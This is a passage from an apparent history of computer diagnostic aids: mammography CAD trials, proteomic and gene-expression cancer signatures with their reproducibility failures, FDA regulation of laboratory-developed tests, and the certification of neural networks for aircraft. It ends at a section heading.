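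Ferris Hall, in an editorial quoted by MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*, called the study the most comprehensive so far and its results surprising and disappointing. But the study had clear limits. Only 156 of the women whose mammograms were read with CAD had cancer, so Fenton and colleagues could not rule out a 20% increase in the number of cancers found. The seven facilities had used the software for an average of only 18 months. R2 had also been improving the software, so critics were always likely to be testing an outdated version. A version with fewer false marks won approval in January 1999, seven months after the original (beudamed), and others followed.

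Fenton's team answered some of these objections with a larger study, *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011). It covered 684,956 women and more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 1998 to 2006, and 25 of the 90 facilities had adopted CAD. The odds that a healthy woman would get a normal result were 13% lower with CAD. If specificity is 90% without CAD, it would fall to about 88.7% with it, which means about 13 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. The researchers found no clear change in sensitivity, and the invasive cancers found with CAD were no smaller or less advanced than those found without it.

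In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues published the largest comparison of digital mammograms read with and without CAD. It covered 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, from 323,973 women screened at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. The table compares their results with those from Fenton's seven facilities in the first study.

| | Fenton 2007, before CAD | Fenton 2007, with CAD | Lehman 2015, without CAD | Lehman 2015, with CAD |
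|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |

The extra false alarms had disappeared by the time of Lehman's study, perhaps because the software had improved or because radiologists had learned to ignore most of its marks. But radiologists still found no more cancers with CAD than without it. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the result.

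Lehman and colleagues also compared how 107 radiologists performed with and without the software. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. This comparison removes differences in skill between users and non-users, but not differences between the women or the clinics, and these radiologists had read a median of 93% of their mammograms with CAD. The researchers advised caution because the result came from a subgroup. It is weak evidence that CAD did harm, much weaker than the evidence from the main comparison that CAD did little good.

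Studies consistently found that radiologists using CAD detected more ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Lehman's radiologists found 1.2 cases per 1,000 women when they used CAD and 0.9 when they did not. The software was good at marking calcium specks, which often accompany this condition. Some of these cases would have become invasive cancers, so finding them may have saved lives, but others would never have caused trouble, and those women had treatment they did not need.

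### One reader with software or two without

In Europe the usual question was whether CAD could replace a second radiologist. European guidelines call for two radiologists to read each mammogram independently (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*). In the United States, only one radiologist usually reads it.

The British CADET II trial directly tested whether CAD could replace the second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that the trial enrolled 31,057 women at three English centres. Of every 30 women, the researchers randomly assigned one to double reading, one to a single reader with CAD, and 28 to both. Nearly all the women therefore had both kinds of reading, so the researchers could compare the two on the same films, as the MAVARIC researchers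 later did with slides.

Among the women whose mammograms were read both ways, double reading found 199 of 227 cancers and single reading with CAD found 198. The centres would have recalled 3.4% of women after double reading and 3.9% after single reading with CAD.

The true detection rates of the two arrangements could differ more than their nearly equal results suggest. At least one arrangement found each of the 227 cancers, so both must have found 170, only the two readers found 29, and only the single reader with CAD found 28. With so many disagreements, chance could hide a true difference of six or seven percentage points in either direction. The trial is still good evidence that a trained reader with the software came close to two readers.

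The trial does not show that CAD helped the single reader, because no group had a single reader working without it. The researchers concluded that CAD could improve on single reading, relying on earlier evidence that two readers find more small cancers than one. If one reader with CAD does as well as two readers, then CAD must help. That reasoning holds only if the trial's single readers were no better or more careful than ordinary readers working alone.

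### Why the results differ

Fenton and Lehman compared clinics or periods with and without CAD, while CADET II compared CAD with a second human reader. British radiologists recalled fewer than 4% of women, but those at Fenton's seven facilities already recalled 10% before they had the software. A CAD mark may help a radiologist who recalls few women reconsider a real oversight, but it may lead one who already recalls many to add more false alarms. The radiologists in CADET II also worked under a research protocol. According to Diagnostic Imaging, Fenton and colleagues suggested that radiologists in ordinary practice follow the instructions for CAD less strictly.

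In many favourable studies, the radiologist recorded an opinion, looked at the computer's marks and then recorded a second opinion. In 2001 Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey used this method on 12,860 women at a breast centre in Texas and reported that the number of cancers found rose from 41 to 49, or by about 20%. An advantage of the method is that the same radiologist reads the same films both times. But a radiologist who knows that the marks are coming may search less carefully the first time, and the marks may recover only what a careful search would have found anyway. The method also cannot show whether radiologists become less careful over years of use.

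Defenders of CAD had better arguments than the age of the software. Yee's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reported a 2008 study that found higher sensitivity with CAD and only a small rise in recalls, and presented it as a rebuttal of Fenton's first paper. Others objected to how such studies calculated sensitivity, because a missed cancer counts only if it is found before the follow-up ends.

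Suppose 100 women have a cancer that is visible on a mammogram. The radiologist finds 80, another 10 are discovered within a year, and the last 10 go undetected until the next screening. Researchers who follow the women for a year know of only 90 cancers, so they calculate a sensitivity of 80/90, or 88.9%. Now suppose CAD helps the radiologist find five of the last 10. The researchers then calculate 85/95, or 89.5%. True sensitivity has risen by five percentage points, but measured sensitivity has risen by only 0.6.

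The objection is correct, and it weakens any conclusion from the sensitivity figures alone. It does not apply to the number of cancers found per 1,000 women, which would rise from 80 to 85 in the same example. Lehman and colleagues found no increase there either. After adjusting for differences between the women, their 95% interval ran from about 16% fewer cancers with CAD to 15% more. A gain of 20%, as in Texas, is therefore unlikely, unless the women whose mammograms were read with CAD had fewer cancers to find for some unmeasured reason.

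### How the marks could fail to help

Radiologists may have begun to ignore the marks because almost all of them were wrong. A radiologist who dismisses thousands of marks for each one that reveals an overlooked cancer gets little practice in recognizing the useful ones. In 2014 Elodia Cole and colleagues reported an experiment with digital mammograms in which the marks hardly influenced radiologists' decisions.

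Radiologists may also have relied on the absence of a mark. Stephen Taplin and colleagues found in 2006 that readers were less likely to judge a visible lesion abnormal if it contained no calcium specks and the software had left it unmarked. This should not happen if radiologists finish reading before looking at the display and never let a missing mark overrule a suspicion, but a busy reader may do neither. Such overreliance is compatible with the other explanation, that radiologists trusted the software too little, because a reader could easily ignore most marks and still find an unmarked image reassuring.

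Payment helps to explain why clinics kept using CAD even though it failed to find more cancers. By 2012, five years after Fenton's first study, radiologists at the clinics Lehman's team followed were using it on 83% of screening mammograms. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost the country more than $400 million a year. In an editorial on their results, Fenton argued that Medicare should stop paying for it, as Imaging Technology News (2015) reported.

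The FDA approved R2's plan for a post-approval study in February 1999 (beudamed), so critics who also blame a lack of follow-up after approval are not quite right. But Medicare's payments did not depend on evidence that CAD improved detection, and academic researchers with public funding ran the large studies that eventually tested this. By the time they published, most clinics that might have served as a comparison were buying the software.

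The FDA moved such aids to a lower risk class in 2020. Its present rule, reproduced in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, requires evidence that readers perform better with the device, which Burhenne and colleagues had not measured. A company may still provide this evidence from an experiment on selected films, but radiologists may behave differently when most of the films are normal. The rule also excludes software that decides which mammograms need more attention, as newer programs did in Sweden.

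### The Swedish trial

The newer programs use deep networks, which have many layers and learn what to look for from large collections of mammograms. A trial called MASAI tested one of them, Transpara, in Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with the software and 52,872 to the usual double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

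The software first gave each woman's mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms with a score of 10, the highest risk, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists saw the scores, and for mammograms with a score of at least 8 they also saw marks on suspicious areas, so most women's images had no marks. Interim results showed that radiologists did 44% less reading.

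*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the full results in January 2026. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screening and the next one. ImageChecker had been approved without such follow-up. HealthDay (2026) reported rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The numbers of cancers below are calculated from these rates and the published sensitivities.

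| | With software | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists who used the software found about 76 more cancers without raising more false alarms. The researchers assigned women at random, so differences between clinics or patients cannot easily explain this result, though they might explain the results of the studies by Fenton and Lehman. The trial is the strongest evidence so far that a computer aid can help radiologists find more breast cancers.

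The result for interval cancers is less certain. The rate was 12% lower with the software, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 82 cases against 93, the true effect could range from about 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to show that the software was not worse than double reading by more than a set margin, and it met that test. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) gives a 16% reduction for invasive interval cancers, but that figure is based on even fewer cases.

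There were 11 fewer interval cancers. If every extra cancer found at screening would otherwise have appeared before the next screening, there should have been about 76 fewer. Chance may account for part of the gap. Most of the other extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden until a later screening, so these women were diagnosed earlier, which may or may not improve their prognosis. Some of the cancers might never have caused symptoms. Counting cancers over one screening interval cannot separate these groups, and the trial has not shown whether fewer women die.

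It also tested the scores, the marks and the new way of assigning readers as a package, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. De Dombal's successors had dealt with a similar problem by giving some doctors the paper form without the computer. A Swedish clinic can adopt the whole package and save a large share of its radiologists' time. But an American clinic with one reader per mammogram has no second reading to drop, and the trial did not compare a single reader's work with and without the software.

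## Molecular signatures for cancer, from 2002

Radiologists could check a computer's marks by eye, but doctors could not check molecular signatures that way. These signatures, which appeared around 2002, turn the levels of several genes or proteins in a sample into a diagnosis or a forecast. New machines could measure thousands of these levels at once, and software searched them for combinations that separated one group of patients from another. In one famous case, nobody knew which proteins were in the combination.

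### A pattern of unknown proteins

Doctors find more than 80% of ovarian cancers late, when only about 35% of patients survive five years. More than 90% survive that long if doctors find the cancer while it is still confined to the ovary. In February 2002, Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that a small blood sample might reveal the disease at that early stage. They worked mainly at the FDA, the National Cancer Institute and Correlogic Systems, a software company in Bethesda, Maryland.

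A technician put serum, the liquid part of the blood, on a coated chip that bound some of the serum's proteins. A laser then knocked the proteins loose and gave them an electric charge, and they flew down a tube to a detector. Light proteins arrive before heavy ones, so the flight time gives a protein's mass divided by its charge, written m/z. The machine recorded the signal strength at 15,200 values of m/z.

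Correlogic's software looked for a few values that separated 50 women with ovarian cancer from 50 without it. It began with hundreds of random sets of 5 to 20 values, scored each by how well it separated the groups, recombined the best sets, and repeated the process. It ended with five values (534, 989, 2111, 2251 and 2465) that separated the groups perfectly. The software could then compare a new sample with the two groups at those five values and label it "cancer", "unaffected" or, if it resembled neither, "new cluster".

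The researchers then tested the software on 116 other samples, hiding the diagnoses from the people running the machine. The software recognized all 50 cancers, including 18 at the earliest stage, and correctly classified 63 of the 66 samples without cancer. Petricoin and colleagues had not identified the proteins behind the five values, but they suggested that the pattern could be used for diagnosis whatever the proteins turned out to be.

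### One woman in 2,500

The software raised 53 alarms in the masked test and 50 were right, a positive predictive value of 94%. CA125, the blood marker that doctors already used, managed about 35% on the same samples. But 43% of these samples came from women with cancer. Petricoin and colleagues themselves put the figure at about one in 2,500 for the women whom doctors would be likely to screen. With the same sensitivity and specificity,

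positive predictive value = (1 × 1/2,500) / (1 × 1/2,500 + 3/66 × 2,499/2,500) ≈ 0.9%.

| | Masked test | Screening 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 50 | 40 |
| Women without cancer | 66 | 99,960 |
| Correct alarms | 50 | 40 |
| False alarms | 3 | about 4,540 |
| Positive predictive value | 94% | 0.9% |

More than 100 women would get a false alarm for each cancer found, and doctors may have to operate to find out whether an ovarian growth is malignant. Petricoin and colleagues wrote that a test for general use would need a predictive value of almost 100%. They thought 94% might be acceptable for women at high risk, but the test would not reach that level among those women either. If one in 100 of them had an undetected cancer, about 18% of the alarms would be right.

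A test on 66 women without cancer was too small to show that the method was ready for general screening. For even half of its alarms to be correct, the method could give false alarms to no more than about one in 2,500 healthy women. To show that with 95% confidence, the researchers would have needed to test about 7,500 healthy women without a false alarm.

### Signals in the noise

Petricoin and colleagues posted their measurements online and later added two more data sets. The second came from running the same 216 blood samples on a different type of chip. For the third, a robot prepared 253 new samples, 162 of them from women with cancer. Baggerly, Morris and Coombes, three statisticians at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, looked for a pattern that held in all three sets. They reported in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum* (2004) that they could not find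 one.

They did find signs that the laboratory had handled the groups differently. In the masked test, the software had put 16 women with other illnesses, such as fibroids or sinusitis, in the "new cluster" category, which counted as correct because it was not "cancer". Their measurements looked very different from all the others in the first set and very similar to those in the second. The laboratory had apparently changed its procedure, perhaps the type of chip, before it ran these samples. If so, the software had detected that change, and its success with these 16 women was no evidence that it could tell other illnesses from cancer.

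In the third set, Baggerly and colleagues could separate all the cancers from all the healthy samples with two values, at m/z 2.79 and 245.2. A singly charged particle at m/z 2.79 would weigh less than a helium atom, so no protein can explain a difference there. The machine records only noise in that region, and noise should be the same for sick and healthy women. The most likely explanation is a batch effect, like the weather in the tank story. Such an effect would have changed the whole measurement, not just the noise.

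The five values that Petricoin's group had published for the second data set did not separate cancers from healthy samples in the third, although both sets used the same type of chip. Another research group reported that 18 values chosen on the second set separated the third perfectly. In *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*, Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007) explained that this was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the third set was so easy to separate that 18 values picked at random did almost as well. Also, at 13 of the 18 published values, the signal was stronger in women with cancer than in healthy women in one set but weaker in the other.

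The case against the original *Lancet* result is less direct. Baggerly and colleagues could not rerun that analysis because the posted data had been irreversibly corrected, and they did not show that the laboratory had treated the main cancer and healthy groups differently. They wrote that they would probably have supported publication if asked. The *Lancet* researchers had, after all, split the samples at random, kept half for the test and hidden the diagnoses. But these precautions cannot reveal a difference in how cancer and healthy samples were handled if it affects both halves equally.

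### The reply, and the end of OvaCheck

Petricoin's group answered that the statisticians had misunderstood the experiments. In their first rebuttal, they stated that they had mixed cases and controls at random on each chip, and argued that the signals at very low mass might reflect real biology. But Baggerly and colleagues pointed out that by December 2004 the group's website described the samples in the third set as "not randomized". In a later study with a more precise machine, Petricoin's group reported perfect sensitivity and specificity, but they had measured all the healthy samples before all the cancers. If a machine drifts during such a run, the drift alone can separate the healthy samples from the cancers. The group replied that they had planned this order and never claimed otherwise.

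Liotta, Lowenthal and colleagues (2005), in *Importance of Communication Between Producers and Consumers of Publicly Available Experimental Data*, complained that people who reanalysed public data without talking to those who had produced it risked drawing wrong conclusions. According to MDedge's *Controversy Erupts Over Proteomics Studies*, they also said that they had deliberately changed the process between experiments to study the effect, so altered measurements were no surprise. That fairly explains why the data sets differ, but it does not help a doctor who needs a test that gives the same answer next year in another laboratory.

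Correlogic was meanwhile preparing to sell OvaCheck, a test based on the same approach but with a different machine and different values. The company's chief executive, Peter Levine, told MDedge that the argument over the old data was "purely academic". Correlogic planned to offer the test through two large laboratory companies, Quest Diagnostics and LabCorp, and argued that the rules for laboratories gave enough oversight. The FDA disagreed, and its *Letter to Correlogic Systems, Inc* (2004) classified the software as a medical device that needed premarket approval. Correlogic then moved the software in-house to avoid applying, as FDAnews' *Correlogic Alters OvaCheck to Avoid PMA Submission* (2004) reported, but it never launched the test in the United States.

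A later version of OvaCheck measured eight proteins and had a narrower purpose. The Gray Sheet's *Correlogic's OvaCheck* describes it as a European test for whether a lump already found in the pelvis was likely to be malignant. Cancer is far more common among women with such a lump than among women in general, so the same specificity would give a much higher predictive value. The SEC's *Asset Purchase Agreement* states that Correlogic filed for bankruptcy in July 2010. BioCentury's *Correlogic, Vermillion deal* reports that a competitor bought nearly all its assets for $435,000.

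### Signatures for choosing drugs at Duke

OvaCheck never reached American patients, but a set of signatures from Duke University did. In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues announced a way to predict which chemotherapy would work for a given patient. Laboratories had tested every chemotherapy drug in use on the same 60 cancer cell lines. For each drug, the Duke team picked the most sensitive and most resistant lines, found the genes whose activity differed most between them, and used those genes to classify patients' tumours.

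Between October 2007 and April 2008, Duke opened three trials in which the signatures helped decide treatment, according to *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), a report by the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government. Doctors at M.D. Anderson had also wanted to use the method, and asked Baggerly and his colleague Kevin Coombes to look into it. The Duke papers did not fully describe what the team had done, so Baggerly and Coombes had to work it out from the published data, as they explain in *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines* (2009).

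| Drug | What they found |
|---|---|
| Doxorubicin | Only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct, and some appeared as both sensitive and resistant |
| Cisplatin | The gene list was off by one row, and four genes on it did not come from the analysis |
| Pemetrexed | The gene list was off by one row, and the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" were reversed |
| Cyclophosphamide | The reported AUC was 0.943, but they could obtain only 0.348 |
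| Temozolomide | The published picture of the signature was the one for cisplatin |

The reversed labels were the most dangerous error, because if the pemetrexed signature had worked, it would have steered patients towards the drug when it was least likely to help them. The signature probably did not work, since Baggerly and Coombes found that its predictions were no better than chance when they repeated the procedure without the errors.

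An oncologist who knows that a high level of a single marker is a bad sign will notice if a report gets this backwards, but nobody has that kind of feeling for a list of 45 genes. The cisplatin list included four genes that the analysis had not produced, and two of those four entries referred to measurements that were not on the type of chip used. Among the four were ERCC1 and ERCC4, which help cells repair the damage cisplatin does to DNA. The Duke team cited them as evidence that the signature made biological sense, which made it easier to believe.

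Duke suspended the trials in 2009, then restarted them after an outside review. In July 2010 more than 30 statisticians wrote to the director of the National Cancer Institute to object. That month, the press reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar, and Duke stopped the trials for good. More than 100 patients had enrolled. Potti and his co-authors retracted the 2006 paper. In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that he had falsified data, although Baggerly and Coombes had described everything they found as simple mistakes.

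### Locking the model

The Institute of Medicine committee wanted rules that would catch both honest and dishonest failures. It started from the premise that signatures are unusually prone to overfitting, because researchers measure far more genes than they have patients. The cisplatin signature came from nine resistant and six sensitive cell lines. There are 5,005 ways to choose six lines out of 15, so a gene with no connection to the drug has about one chance in 2,500 of separating the two groups perfectly, in one direction or the other. On a chip with 20,000 such genes, about eight will do so by chance. A signature built from those eight would classify all 15 lines correctly but would be useless for predicting resistance in other samples.

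The committee's main remedy was to lock the model. Before the decisive test, the developers write down every step from the raw measurement to the answer, and then change nothing. Besides the list of genes, the record has to include how the laboratory prepares the sample, how the software corrects and scales the measurements, the weight of each gene, and the threshold. Someone who doesn't know what happened to the patients then applies the locked model to samples the developers didn't use to build it.

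The Duke method shows why the list must include the scaling. To combine predictions for four drugs, the team used a formula that gave every patient a score above 1, which is impossible for a probability. They then rescaled the scores so that the highest in the group was 1 and the lowest was 0. A patient's result therefore depended on who else was in the group, and a patient tested alone could not have had a result. Baggerly and Coombes found that the team had used three different rules for combining drugs in its papers, so nobody could tell which rule the published tests had supported.

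After the test on independent samples, the committee wanted a certified clinical laboratory to check that it could run the model reliably. Only then could the model cross what the report called a "bright line" into a trial where it affected treatment. Any later change to the model would require new validation, and a substantial one might require restarting the trial. The committee also wanted developers to release their data and computer code, because Baggerly and Coombes had needed a lot of work to find errors that a working copy of the program might have exposed quickly.

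Locking the model would not have fixed the ovarian cancer test, because Petricoin and colleagues had already set their five values before the software analyzed the masked samples. The problem was that the samples were not independent, since they had passed through the same laboratory in the same period. A locked model has to be tested on samples that other people have collected and handled, preferably with samples from sick and healthy patients mixed at every stage. Locking also prevents a model from learning from new cases, which Petricoin and colleagues had hoped theirs would do. The FDA later let makers of AI devices plan some updates in advance.

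### How MammaPrint and Oncotype DX produce a score

Two signatures for breast cancer did much better. Many women with early breast cancer have chemotherapy after surgery even though they would have stayed well without it, and doctors wanted to know which women could safely skip it.

MammaPrint, from the Dutch company Agendia, measures the activity of 70 genes. Laura van 't Veer and colleagues chose them in 2002 by comparing tumours from 78 young women, 34 of whom had developed cancer elsewhere in the body within five years. They averaged each gene's activity across the women who had stayed well. A new patient's score was the correlation between her 70 measurements and these 70 averages. It would be 1 if her measurements rose and fell in exactly the same pattern as the averages, and near 0 if the patterns were unrelated. In the original version, a score above 0.4 meant low risk.

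Early results overstated how well the signature worked. In a study of 295 women, some of whom had also supplied the training data, the cancer spread about five times as fast among "high-risk" women as among the others. When researchers tested the signature on 302 women from other European hospitals in 2006, the ratio was a little over two. The signature was still useful, and the lower ratio was a more realistic estimate of what a new hospital could expect.

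Oncotype DX, from Genomic Health in California, uses 16 cancer-related genes and five others that correct for the quality of the sample. Its developers published the formula in 2004:

score = 20 × (1.04P + 0.47H − 0.34E + 0.10I + 0.05C − 0.08G − 0.07B − 6.7).

P is the average activity of five genes that are active when cells divide. H summarizes two genes linked to the growth signal HER2, E summarizes four linked to oestrogen, and I averages two involved in invading nearby tissue. C, G and B are single genes. One unit on each measurement's scale means a doubling, so doubling the activity of the division genes adds about 21 points to the score, and doubling that of the oestrogen genes subtracts about 7. The laboratory reports scores below 0 as 0 and scores above 100 as 100.

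The developers chose the genes from 250 candidates, using data from 447 patients. They fixed the formula and thresholds before the decisive test, a practice the Institute of Medicine recommended eight years later. They then applied the formula to stored tumours from 668 women in an old trial of the hormone drug tamoxifen. Within ten years, the cancer had spread in 6.8% of the women with low scores and 30.5% of those with high scores.

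The choice of genes is harder to justify than the arithmetic, because the two lists share only one gene. In 2011 David Venet and colleagues found that 28 of 47 published signatures predicted the course of breast cancer no better than random sets of genes of the same size. This is probably because cell division affects the activity of a large share of all genes, so almost any long list reflects it. An expert panel, whose conclusions CancerNetwork summarized, had already decided that much of the information in these signatures came from genes involved in cell growth. This gives doctors a rough explanation of why the scores work, but it also means they should not read much into any particular gene.

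### Trials that withheld chemotherapy

Like the pneumonia models, a signature can predict outcomes accurately and still be a bad guide to treatment. This time researchers could settle the question with a randomized trial, because oncologists were unsure whether some women needed chemotherapy.

The MINDACT trial enrolled 6,693 women in Europe from 2007 to 2011 and assessed each woman's risk both by MammaPrint and by the usual clinical facts, such as tumour size. The two assessments disagreed for about a third of the women. In the more important group, 1,550 women had a high clinical risk but a low MammaPrint risk, and nearly all of them agreed to be randomly assigned to have chemotherapy or not. TAILORx, an American-led trial, randomly assigned 6,711 women with Oncotype DX scores from 11 to 25 to take hormone drugs either alone or with chemotherapy.

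| | MINDACT | TAILORx |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | MammaPrint | Oncotype DX |
| Results published | 2016 | 2018 |
| Length of follow-up | 5 years | 9 years |
| No distant spread, with chemotherapy | 95.9% | 95.0% |
| No distant spread, without chemotherapy | 94.4% | 94.5% |

(The MINDACT figures also count deaths from any cause.)

TAILORx is the stronger result. It was designed to show that hormone drugs alone were not worse than hormone drugs with chemotherapy by more than a set margin, and it did. About two-thirds of the women in the trial had scores in this middle range, so the finding spared many women a harsh treatment. MINDACT had the narrower main aim of showing that at least 92% of the women who skipped chemotherapy would be alive without distant spread after five years. The figure was 94.7%, with a 95% confidence interval starting at 92.5%. The trial was too small to settle whether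 the gap of 1.5 percentage points between women who had chemotherapy and those who skipped it was real.

Both results differed by age. In TAILORx, women of 50 or under with scores from 16 to 25 did somewhat better with chemotherapy. In MINDACT, chemotherapy made almost no difference after eight years to women over 50. Among younger women, 93.6% of those who had it were alive without distant spread, compared with 88.6% of those who did not. Chemotherapy often shuts down the ovaries of younger women, which may explain the benefit. Neither signature includes the patient's age, so a doctor has to consider it separately.

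MINDACT also had a batch effect. In 2009 a change in the solution used to extract genetic material shifted the scores, and for several months the laboratory placed some women in the wrong risk group. Because the laboratory was repeating one fixed procedure on a continuing series of patients, its staff could notice the shift, trace it and correct the scores.

### The FDA's category for non-transparent tests

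In February 2007 the FDA cleared MammaPrint through the De Novo route, after Agendia applied voluntarily. Genomic Health sold Oncotype DX without FDA clearance, as the laboratory trade magazine CLP noted that year. The company could do so because it ran every test in its own laboratory.

The FDA has long claimed authority over laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and uses, but had generally chosen not to exercise it. A notice in the Federal Register (2006) explained that the agency already regulated the main ingredients of such tests and trusted skilled laboratories to combine them. Neither reason applied to a molecular signature, whose most important ingredient was an algorithm that no regulator had examined. The notice announced draft guidance that would hold signature tests to the same rules as other medical devices.

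A revised draft, FDA's *In Vitro Diagnostic Multivariate Index Assays* (2007), defined the category as any test that combines several measurements into one result for a patient, if the derivation of that result is "non-transparent and cannot be independently derived or verified by the end user". The draft excluded well-known public formulas, such as the Framingham score for heart disease, because doctors could calculate and interpret them on their own. Publishing a formula would not always have exempted a test. The draft listed gene tests for breast cancer prognosis as an example, since a doctor would still depend on the developer to explain what a score of 18 meant for a patient.

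Hart and Wyatt had argued in 1990 that black boxes need stronger evidence, and the draft would have made much the same idea policy. The amount of evidence still depended on how a test would be used. A test might need only clearance if its maker offered it for forecasting recurrence, but premarket approval if it was offered for deciding who should have chemotherapy.

Laboratories objected that the definition was vague and might cover routine tests. An anonymous source told CLP that companies already spent $40 million to $70 million developing such a test, and that the FDA's plans would double or triple the cost. A manager at a company already seeking clearance expected a delay of only 6 to 12 months. Elissa Passiment, who represented laboratory scientists, supported the FDA's concern. She said laboratories that bought these tests could not validate the software, so they could not know whether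 their results meant anything.

The FDA never finished the guidance and instead acted against individual tests. In 2008 it told LabCorp that the company had no legal authority to market OvaSure, another blood test for ovarian cancer (*FDA Takes Action on Ovarian Cancer Screening Test*). In 2010 the agency decided to write one policy for all laboratory-developed tests rather than single out those with opaque algorithms. That plan met wider opposition, and the FDA shelved its 2014 draft in 2016. A bill to settle the question failed in Congress in 2022.

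In May 2024 the FDA issued a final rule that would have phased in its device requirements for laboratory-developed tests over four years. Laboratory associations sued, and on March 31, 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down, holding that such tests are professional services, not devices. The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the FDA restored the old wording of its regulations. In 2026 a laboratory can still sell a signature it developed and runs in-house without showing the FDA any evidence. Federal inspectors check how well the laboratory measures the genes, but not whether the score predicts what the laboratory claims. New York State reviews the evidence for that claim for tests on its residents, and Medicare's contractors ask for it before paying for many of these tests.

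## Neural networks in aircraft and industrial plant, from 1989

Unlike an American laboratory with a molecular signature, the maker of an airliner's flight controls has to satisfy a regulator before the aircraft carries passengers. Engineers still had good reasons to try neural networks in aircraft. In July 1989 an engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa and disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could steer only by varying the thrust of the other two engines. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived the crash landing at the Sioux City airport. Nobody had programmed a flight computer for an aircraft in that state, but a network might learn how a damaged aircraft responds. Industrial engineers were interested for a similar reason, since many of their processes were too complicated to describe with equations. The hard part was showing that the network would not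 itself cause an accident.

### Tracing code to requirements

The main standard for airborne software, DO-178, sorts programs into five levels by the harm a failure could cause, from A (catastrophic) to E (none). At the stricter levels, developers must trace every piece of code back to a written requirement. For example, one requirement might be that a warning sounds if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. One line of the program compares the height with 500 and another checks the wheels, and an inspector can check which requirement each line serves. Testers also record which parts of the program their tests have run. If the tests for all the requirements never reach some part, either the tests are incomplete or the program does something that the requirements don't include.

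The aerospace engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why both checks fail for a neural network. No requirement corresponds to an individual weight. Every neuron is involved in every calculation, so a single test can run 100% of the program, and full coverage is almost no evidence of thorough testing.

Nabney, Paven and colleagues, in *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, compared the software that trains and runs a network to a compiler, and the weights to the machine code a compiler produces. The software is short and general, and inspectors can check it in the usual way. But the weights, unlike ordinary machine code, have no human-written program behind them that an inspector could read to understand them, only the training data.

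Tracing code to requirements does not show that the requirements are right. The software that pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft before they crashed in 2018 and 2019 did what its designers had specified, but it was acting on false readings from a sensor. Still, investigators could find the rule responsible and Boeing could rewrite it.

### Three million hours

If people can't establish that a network is safe by inspecting it, the evidence has to come from testing. Suppose dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of no failures in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when T ≈ 3/λ. The same calculation bounds the error rate of a classifier that makes no errors in its test.

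| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one machine running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| Under one failure in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Under one in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years |
| Under one in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Aviation regulators generally want catastrophic failures to be rarer than the last of these rates. A hundred machines could accumulate three million hours in about three and a half years, but one failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 million. Retraining the network would restart the count, because the new weights make it a different system. A simulator can run faster than real time, but its hours count only to the extent that it reproduces the conditions that cause failures.

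Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in 1993 how little a clean record says about the future. If engineers begin by considering every failure rate equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is

∫ t e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) dλ = t/2t = 1/2,

with the integral taken over all rates from zero upwards. Even after three million perfect hours, the system has only an even chance of lasting another three million.

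The same arithmetic applies to conventional software. DO-178 therefore relies on evidence about how developers specified, wrote and checked a program, rather than on a measured failure rate. Nobody has shown by testing that this evidence guarantees a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. But it gives a regulator something to examine besides test results, and developers of neural networks had much less of it to offer.

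### Networks in industry

In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, published a review by Paulo Lisboa of neural networks in safety-related industry. He found products already in routine use, including systems for cancer screening and detecting fires in office blocks. He expected the technology to improve safety and recommended a common procedure for designing, checking and operating networks, based on good practice in statistics and neural computing. He also wanted developers to make networks easier to understand and to detect inputs that differed from the training data.

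Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, cite Lisboa's review but emphasize that networks in safety-related work had been used only in advisory roles. That description does not quite fit a fire detector, which sounds the alarm without human approval. But people can also notice a fire themselves, and a false alarm usually causes only an unnecessary evacuation, whereas an aircraft's crew may have no time to correct a bad command from a network.

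### The Lloyd's Register method

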